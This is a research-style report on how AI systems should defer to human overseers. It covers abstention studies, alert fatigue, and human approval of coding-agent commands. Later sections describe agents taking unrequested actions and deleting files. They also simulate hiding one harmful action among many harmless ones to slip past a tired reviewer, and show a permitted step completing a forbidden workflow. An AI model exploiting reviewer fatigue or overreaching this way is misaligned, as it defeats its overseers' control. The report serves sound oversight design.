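A prediction set that lists every possible answer shows the overseer only that the AI couldn't rule any out, so the developer could have the system give no answer instead. Language models often guess when they are unsure, because their training rewards guessing. Withholding those guesses may prevent mistakes, depending on how people handle the cases returned to them.

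### Coverage and error

Selective prediction means showing the AI's answer in some cases and withholding it in others, usually those where the AI's confidence is lowest. Abstention means withholding the answer and leaving the decision to the person. Coverage is the share of cases the AI answers.

Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 code changes is safe to merge. It is 95% confident in 40 judgements (38 right), 80% confident in another 40 (32 right) and 50% confident in the last 20 (10 right).

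| Rule | Coverage | Errors among the answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100% | 20% |
| Withhold answers below 60% confidence | 80% | 12.5% |
| Withhold answers below 90% confidence | 40% | 5% |

A stricter rule lowers both coverage and error, provided that the AI's confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers.

The reviewer still has to decide the withheld cases. Under the middle rule, 70 of the 80 answers she sees are right. If she accepts them all and gets 14 of the other 20 cases right herself, she decides 84 cases correctly, compared with 80 if she always follows the AI. If she gets only 10 of the 20 right, her total is 80, which is no better than always following the AI.

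Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a rule for photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. An AI gave each photograph a score m, from 0 for no animal to 1 for an animal, and the rule withheld its answer when the score fell between two limits:

θ₁ ≤ m ≤ θ₂

The researchers searched for the limits that gave the AI and people the highest combined accuracy, while capping the share of photographs that people had to judge. Under the rule they chose, the AI withheld about 1% of its answers. It was right on 98% of the photographs it answered, and 58% of its withheld answers were right.

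### The neutrality assumption

Bondi and colleagues calculated the combined accuracy using labels that volunteers had given earlier, without an AI. Most evaluations of selective prediction similarly rely on the neutrality assumption, which is that a person who learns that the AI has abstained decides exactly as she would if there were no AI.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulates clinicians who keep their original decision whenever the system withholds a prediction. The study used emergency department records and a second model designed to identify the first model's mistakes. Under the simulation's fixed rules, clinicians always accepted a displayed warning for some patients, such as the elderly, and accepted it 20% of the time for the others. In one test, on patients returning within 30 days, the clinicians' decisions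 alone had an AUROC of 0.905. This fell to 0.814 when they saw every prediction and rose to 0.914 under the best withholding rule. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how clinicians would interpret a missing alert.

Real clinicians might work harder on a case because it was difficult for the AI. They might also take the missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Withholding the only answer

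Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption themselves. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs on which the rule had withheld the AI's answer. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures below follow from the averages in the paper.

| Message | Photographs judged correctly |
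|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

People did better when they knew that the AI had deferred to them. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took this as a sign that the photograph was hard and so concentrated more, but they did not measure how long people spent on it. Also showing people the AI's prediction removed most of the gain.

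Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The photographs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the AI too. When the AI was right, most people were already right without its help, so its prediction had few mistakes to correct.

The neutrality assumption was therefore wrong here, though the effect was welcome. The test was imperfect because the people who saw no message on a photograph knew about the AI and had seen its messages on others. Even with the best message, people were right only 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Individual volunteers had earlier been right on 96% of photographs in general, so a developer who expected the same accuracy on those the AI declined to answer would greatly overestimate what people could add.

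Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, compared abstention with suggestions that were always right or always wrong. They asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". People classified these correctly 76% of the time with right suggestions, 69% when the system abstained and 42% with wrong suggestions. More than half of those who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

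People rated the abstaining system as no less competent or trustworthy than the others, which should reassure developers who fear that abstention will damage trust. But Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment had no group that worked without an AI, so it can't show whether abstention is neutral.

### Withholding one answer out of several

Many systems give several answers about one case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a system withholds only some of them. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. Each cause has its own treatment. Some patients have several of these causes at once, and others have none.

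Jabbour and colleagues had 259 clinicians judge three cases without AI and then six with an AI that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned 125 of the clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead. The table covers only the decisions affected by those scores. An unneeded treatment is one given to a patient without the condition, and a missed treatment is one not given to a patient who has it.

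| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments | Correct diagnoses | Missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% | 63% | 39% |
| Scores that were nearly all wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% | 53% | 44% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% | 62% | 46% |

When the AI abstained, unneeded treatments fell back to about their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% without AI to 42%, was statistically significant. Total accuracy was not significantly lower than without AI, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy could have missed this increase.

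The evidence for this harm is weaker than it looks from the treatment figures alone. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome Jabbour and colleagues registered in advance, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose too, but not significantly. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing score as evidence against the condition. Suppose a clinician sees a score of 85 for pneumonia, 20 for heart failure and the deferral message for COPD. She may assume that the AI would have given COPD a high score if it had found signs of it. Pneumonia may also come to mind more easily because the screen shows it as likely. She is unlikely to have forgotten COPD altogether, since the form asked for the likelihood of each condition. Clinicians also had to tick a statement that the AI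 "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue, but this doesn't prove that they understood it.

An AI's abstention is sometimes evidence about the case. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have heart failure and the AI abstains on 20 of the 100. If 8 of those 20 have heart failure, the rate is still 40%, and the abstention alone gives a doctor no reason to change her estimate. If only 4 do, the rate is 20% and she should lower it. She can't know which applies unless the developer measures the rate among abstentions and tells her.

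A system in actual use would probably do worse than this one, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the AI's 135 scores, and only about a tenth of those 28 were right. A system in use would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence instead. It would show some wrong scores, which lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points in the study. It would also hide more of the right scores, which had raised accuracy from 76% to over 80% on the remaining decisions.

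Training might reduce the problem. Missed treatments were 13 points higher under abstention than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but only 2 points higher among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the cause.

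### What abstaining does to the advice that follows

Abstention can also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment on personal finance. The 455 people in the analysis made eight decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

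One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. The "self-rated experts" are the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Group | AI's policy | Switched to the AI's option (last two) | Good final choice (middle four) | Good final choice (last two) |
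|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | always advised | 38% | 85% | 78% |
| Self-rated experts | sometimes abstained | 53% | 82% | 87% |
| Everyone else | always advised | 73% | 93% | 90% |
| Everyone else | sometimes abstained | 68% | 84% | 85% |

Abstention made people who rated themselves as experts more willing to take later advice, and everyone else slightly less willing. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the decrease among everyone else could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

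Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own views, and that they get a rest when the AI abstains. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale). Their acceptance also rose by 15 points, but in the paper's own analysis the lower burden explains only about 2 of those points.

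Part of the effect may come from the advice given to the comparison group. When the AI would have abstained for the other group, it told these people to choose the other good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. The experiment compared abstention with advice that was often pointless. Experts the AI had disagreed with more often were no less willing to accept its later advice, but that group had only 55 experts.

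Wolczynski and colleagues withheld the AI's advice at random to separate people's reactions from the quality of any particular rule for abstaining. The advice was always sound, so people lost good advice whenever the AI abstained. Over the last six decisions combined, self-rated experts made good choices about equally often under both policies (83% and 84%), but everyone else did worse with the abstaining AI (84%, against 92%). A rule that withheld mainly bad advice would harm them less.

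The experiment mainly measured whether people accepted the AI's advice, but on the last two decisions people often gained nothing by switching because they had already chosen a good option. The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

### What should the message say?

The experiments used several messages, but few compared one with another:

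| What the overseer sees | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Less accurate than with a deferral message (Bondi and colleagues) |
| A statement that the AI has abstained | More accurate in the wildlife task, more missed treatments in the clinical one |
| An abstention with a reason | Not tested |
| An abstention with the uncertain answer | Less accurate than the abstention alone (Bondi and colleagues) |
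| An answer with a calibrated low confidence | Not compared with abstention |

Silence is probably the worst way for an AI to decline to answer, because the overseer can't tell an abstention from a case the AI never examined or one where it found no problem. A code reviewer who sees no comment on a file may assume the AI approved it.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested giving reasons for refusals, but measured people's opinions instead of their decisions. They showed 599 people 18 questions with responses from an AI. Some responses were true and some false, and for most people two or four were refusals. Half of the people who saw refusals saw only that the AI was unable to answer. The others also saw a reason, either that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

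Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Which reason people saw made no difference, but an overseer might try to resolve the conflict if the reason was "conflicting information" and look elsewhere if it was "not enough information".

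Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Training a model on satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to guess instead of refusing. People also rated the other answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of an AI that never did. However, participants had no decisions to make, so false answers had no consequences for them.

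Interviews with users of AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research, suggest that people who need an answer for their work react differently when the AI declines to give one. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user said "I don't know" was "half of the answer", but another said they would just use Google if it kept happening. An overseer who does that ends up relying on an answer without a calibrated confidence level.

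The choice between abstaining and showing a low confidence matters most when overseers have different action thresholds. A rule that withholds every answer below 60% confidence hides the difference between 55% and 5%, which a reviewer could use to decide whether to check a change or reject it unread. However, the wildlife experiment suggests that an answer can sway people towards it even when they know it is uncertain. That experiment didn't show a confidence percentage, and a calibrated one might have worked better.

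### Does abstention protect judgement or only change the errors?

The main argument for abstention is that a wrong suggestion tends to do more harm than a right one does good. In the laptop and jacket task, people were right 76% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, 42% when it was wrong, and 69% when the AI abstained. If people responded the same way to suggestions on the ambiguous phrases, suggestions would beat abstention only if the AI were right on more than 79% of those phrases, and an AI is unlikely to be that accurate on the cases it finds hardest. In the wildlife task, a right prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Showing the withheld predictions would therefore help only if the AI were right on more than 63% of those photographs, and it was right on 58%.

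*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to an AI's advice were less willing to decline a question, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. An AI that abstains could therefore leave an overseer freer to decline too, which might mean asking a colleague or ordering another test.

The clinical experiment is the best evidence that abstention can introduce errors of its own. How much these errors matter depends on how harmful a missed treatment is compared with an unneeded one. If it is w times as harmful, Jabbour and colleagues' figures imply that the total harm among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it is 31w + 40 without AI, 41w + 55 with the wrong scores and 42w + 41 under abstention. Abstention is worse than having no AI at any value of w, but better than showing the wrong scores when w is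 below 14. The estimates are too imprecise to make 14 a reliable threshold. Still, withholding a score that is almost certainly wrong looks like the right decision for most treatments, even if it doesn't restore the clinician's unaided judgement.

When an AI gives only one answer per case, the evidence favours withholding an answer that is little better than a guess and telling the overseer that it was withheld. When the AI gives several answers per case, the message also has to keep the overseer from taking a missing answer as a sign that there is no problem. Suppose an AI checks code changes for security holes, slow queries and missing tests, and abstains on security. The display could read: "Security not assessed. Of past changes with this message, 15% had a security fault." A reviewer who checks any change with more than a 10% chance of a security fault would then know to check this one.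 None of these experiments tested a message that gave such a rate.

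## How many warnings can a reviewer receive before attention fails?

Abstention messages, low confidence figures and approval requests help only if the reviewer reads them. Reviewers get tired and learn that most warnings are false alarms, but the cost-loss model treats every check alike, however many came before it. A warning threshold that is right for an ideal reviewer may therefore produce so many warnings that a real one stops reading them.

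### Why most flags are false

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A detector flags 9 of the 10, along with 2% of the harmless actions, which comes to 200. The reviewer receives 209 flags, and only 9 of them, or 4%, are real. In general, if a share r of all actions is harmful, and the detector flags a share s of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that a flag is real is

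rs / (rs + f(1 − r))

With r = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, 4.3% of flags are real. Someone who hears that the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones might expect most flags to be real. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare harmful actions are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on computer security teams, cites measurements from one large workplace where only about one daily alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

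A stricter detector might flag 7 of the 10 harmful actions and only 20 harmless ones:

| | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Total flags | 209 | 27 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | 26% |

If the reviewer examines every flag equally well, the looser detector stops more harm. Its 182 extra flags include two more harmful actions, so each extra flag has a 1.1% chance of being real. If a check takes five minutes and a missed harm would waste 5,000 minutes, the action threshold is 0.1%, so the extra flags are worth checking.

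But if the extra flags reduce her attention, she becomes more likely to miss the other seven harmful actions. If she recognises 90% of the harmful actions among 27 flags but only 60% among 209, she stops an average of 6.3 with the stricter detector and 5.4 with the looser one. She stops more with the stricter detector whenever the share she recognises among 209 flags is below 7/9, or 78%, of the share she recognises among 27.

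Her attention could fall much further than that. LeClerc mentions earlier research on probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If she did this and chose flags at random, she would check 4% of the looser detector's flags and find 0.4 harmful actions a month. With the stricter detector, she would check 26% and find 1.8.

A stricter setting can also leave the reviewer with harder cases. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who checked whether a face recognition system had wrongly matched photographs of two different people. Stricter settings produced fewer wrong matches, but at the strictest setting, the share of wrong matches that reviewers detected was less than half what it was at lower settings. Similarly, the 20 harmless actions that the stricter detector still flags may be the ones that look most dangerous,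 so the reviewer may mistakenly block a larger share of them.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Weather forecasters worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms stop responding to warnings. Studies of real storms conflict on whether this happens. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) lists four studies which found that false alarms made people less likely to shelter from tornadoes. It also cites one study of tornado warnings and one of hurricanes that found no clear effect, and two with mixed results. Most of these studies rely on self-reports and compare people in different places, who differ in more than the number of false alarms they have experienced.

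Experiments can separate false alarms from these other differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used a version of the road-salting game in which 388 students made decisions for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the action threshold was 20%. Except for a control group, everyone received advice on whether to salt. The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the advice changed to "salt", and half of the advised players also saw the chance itself. LeClerc's dissertation gives the details:

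| Chance of freezing at which the advice was to salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Average nightly cost, advice only | Average nightly cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Players in the control group, who saw only a temperature, also averaged $1,084. Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% saved players $16 a night, which could be due to chance. Adding the probability to the 20% advice saved $59 and made players follow the advice more often. Players trusted the advice more when there were fewer false alarms, even at the 40% threshold, where they did better by often ignoring it.

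The cry-wolf effect is hard to isolate here. Following the 10% advice perfectly would have cost about $43 a night more than following the 20% advice perfectly, so players given the 10% advice could have made worse decisions without trusting the system any less. However, LeClerc found that players followed the 10% advice significantly less than the 20% or 30% advice, after allowing for what they would have done without it.

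The experiment also covered a narrow range, with 53% to 68% of warnings false. Reducing the share of false warnings from 64% to 60% made little difference, but this doesn't show what would happen if it fell from 96% to 74% for a reviewer of agent actions.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues created a larger difference in false-alarm rates in an online experiment in the UK. In each of ten seasons, people stated how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. They saw the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was at least 60%. For the first nine seasons, some people saw accurate forecasts, and about a quarter of their warnings were false. Others saw forecasts that often overstated the risk, and more than half of their warnings were false. In the tenth season, when everyone's forecasts were accurate, people who had seen more false alarms would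 pay less for protection after a warning. But this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability they saw.

People who had experienced more missed alarms paid more for protection, whether or not they received a warning. If a reviewer reacted the same way, one serious harm that the detector missed could make her check unflagged actions too, which would defeat the purpose of a stricter setting.

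### Alarms that show how likely the harm is

A graded alarm shows how likely a problem is, not only whether that likelihood has crossed a threshold. If the stricter detector's 27 flags are all among the looser one's 209, a display could mark those 27 "26% likely to be harmful" and the other 182 "1% likely". The reviewer could check the 27 first and then decide how many of the rest to check.

The best evidence for graded alarms is LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, in which adding a probability helped. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found something similar in a simpler game, in which people chose between paying a cost and risking a loss. Plain recommendations were better at getting people to stay with the choice that would have been best without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when the forecast called for that. Recommendations to depart sounded certain,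 so false alarms discredited them more. Forecasts that included both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the system had turned risks into recommendations did not clearly substitute for showing the risks.

Someone supervising an agent usually lets it continue, so a warning to stop it should probably include a probability. One harmless action doesn't contradict "26% likely to be harmful" the way it contradicts "this command is dangerous".

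Graded alarms may work less well when the probabilities are very low, as they often will be for agent actions. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk, and a reviewer might do this with "1% likely to be harmful" even if her threshold for acting is 0.1%. A display could instead give the relative risk. In the example, an action with a 4.3% chance of being harmful is 43 times as likely to be harmful as the average action. But medical research suggests that relative risks can make people too cautious, so reviewers might miss fewer harms but make more unnecessary checks.

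### What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. A research company paid 1,053 developers to do coding work with the agent. The developers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

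Only 143 of the developers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. An automated classifier, which examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that people had approved, and people rejected only 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

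Anthropic has an interest in this result. The classifier is part of its product and, according to the post, will replace manual approval by default, and an agent that stops less often does more work. The developers in the test had none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

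The 89% also doesn't measure false alarms, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both error rates for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. At the measured rates, a month with 10 harmful actions among 10,000 would produce about 48 blocks, 8 of them justified. The earlier post acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

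Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

People can do much better when they expect danger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two-thirds of them. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer.

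Players caught 88% of the obvious threats in the game, while developers caught only 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. This gap suggests that most of the developers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, although the groups also differed in other ways, since the players had chosen to play a game about security. Even so, only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

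### Does frequent approval mean that people aren't looking?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and suggests that many approve by reflex. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if only 10 in 10,000 were harmful. A user who rejects 3% might be reading every request carefully or rejecting a few at random.

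Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. Plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to relate to what the user wants. But a user might reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are better at finding dangerous steps in plans than in commands.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Over roughly the same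 period, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits this pattern best. However, developers updated all four main agents during the study, which may have improved their code, and better code would also need fewer comments and deserve more approvals. Reviewers were also far from approving everything, since they approved only 37% of changes. The data can't show that their decisions became worse without a count of the faults they let through.

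A person can approve something harmful even after checking it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people programming tasks in which the agent's work had a hidden defect. In 65 of 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the mandatory one, but in 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example that already worked or asking the agent to check its code. Asking these people to pay more attention might not have helped, because they needed to know what to look for.

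Some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. This is a problem for systems that learn from past approvals which actions to allow. If a user approves 50 file deletions without reading them, the system might learn to allow file deletions.

### How much can one reviewer handle?

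Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets worse. Her chance of catching a harmful action at the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is her capacity. If C is 50, she catches every harmful action among the first 50 requests, 80% of those that arrive at the 60th, and 20% of those that arrive at the 90th or later.

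In the example at the start of this section, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would catch all 7 harmful actions that the stricter detector flagged. With the looser detector, her average reliability over 209 flags would be 47%, so she would catch 4.2 of the 9. This assumes she gets no rest between flags. If the flags were spread over a month of working days, about ten a day, she might stay within her capacity with either detector.

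Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, with an AI guard deciding which ones to send to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

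In every case, sending all actions to the reviewer was worse than letting the guard approve some of them. But as Turan says, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the curve is not based on measurements of real people.

Anthropic reports a fall from 17% to 5%, which is the closest thing to a real measurement. A fall that large would leave the later catch rate at less than a third of the earlier one, far below the 78% at which the stricter detector becomes better. But Anthropic's developers caught few dangerous commands even at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. The right number of requests could therefore be much lower than the model suggests, and no study has measured it.

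An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who had a capacity of 25 actions. When the guard sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

How many warnings a reviewer receives also depends on what counts as risky. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles. In its pragmatic role it called 87 of them safe, and in its cautious role only 45. A cautious team would therefore send its reviewer 80 actions, about twice as many as the 38 a pragmatic team would send. These judgements came from a model, but human teams probably differ in a similar way.

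### Would asking less often help?

If an agent's mistakes can be undone, asking the user to confirm every step usually wastes time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the trade-off between the time spent confirming steps and the time spent finding and redoing bad work later. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 2% of steps wrong, a check takes one minute, and every step from the first mistake onwards takes one minute to redo. Checking and redoing then take about 102 minutes per 100 steps if the user checks every step, about 20 minutes if they check every 10 steps, and about 40 if they check every 50. An action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database without a backup, needs its own check beforehand.

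Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. People in that mode catch no dangerous commands, so asking less often might help if it leads them to keep the requests on, even if they still miss most of those commands.

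However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that asking people less often didn't make them more careful. In this preregistered experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

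| How people controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An AI allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| People wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The AI in the second row always asked about the seven unrequested actions, so 70% of its requests were about a real problem, compared with 39% in the first row. People blocked no more of those actions. This is some evidence against the idea that people pay closer attention when a larger share of the warnings are real. But 18 requests in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, and some people may have been happy to have the insurance.

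The rules did worse than asking people to approve every action, by 20 percentage points after adjustment. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

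Part of that gap may come from who received the requests, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see them. That can't explain why the rules blocked less overall, because the 40% includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. People may have assumed that a request covered by their own rules had already passed some check, but Yan's experiment can't show the reason. People felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so asking them how in control they felt would not have revealed the difference.

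### Grouping requests by consequence

Yan's rules grouped actions by consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, or accessing private information. Three groups included both requested and unrequested actions. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the requested airport ride as well as an unrequested $25 lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But every action involving private information was unrequested, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that group. Narrower rules, such as allowing payments only to companies the user has paid before, might let people settle more decisions in advance, but Yan did not test them.

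Another approach is to describe what an action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative requests in 31 of its 290 reports.

An action can also be harmful only because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request gives no sign of a problem.

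Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four displays:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
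| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the command details helped about as much as then adding the instructions and the log of earlier steps. Organising the same facts around the consequence improved results by about 8 more percentage points after adjustment, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

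This display suits a small number of flagged actions much better than it suits every action. If the same rates applied to the agent that takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, replacing the short description with the consequence display for every action would stop about three more harmful actions. It would also take 47 more hours and lead the reviewer to refuse nearly 600 more harmless actions. Using it only for the looser detector's 209 flags would add about an hour.

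Teams could also decide together which actions need approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends this because developers' habits vary so much. It also recommends recording agents' actions, since only 20% of the developers logged or audited them.

### Planting errors to test attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking changes approved during a long run of approvals. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper tested them.

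A team could also plant fake harmful actions among the real requests, as the research company did for Anthropic, and block them automatically if the reviewer approves them. This would measure how often she catches harmful actions, which approval rates can't measure. If she rejected 12 of 20 planted actions, her estimated catch rate would be 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

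Planted errors might also keep the reviewer alert, because she would find something more often. Adding 20 of them to the looser detector's 209 flags would raise the share of flags that appeared harmful from 4% to 13%. The high catch rate in Wauters's game is consistent with planted errors keeping people alert, but Anthropic's test planted only one command per person, so it couldn't show whether planting errors improves attention afterwards. The planted errors would also have to resemble real attacks, or she would learn to recognise them instead of the attacks.

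For now, their clearest use is choosing how many warnings to send. The team could run the looser detector for some months and the stricter one for others, with the same number of planted errors in each. If the reviewer's catch rate with 209 flags is less than 78% of her rate with 27 flags, the stricter detector stops more harm.

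## Which cases should go to a human reviewer, and what should that reviewer see?

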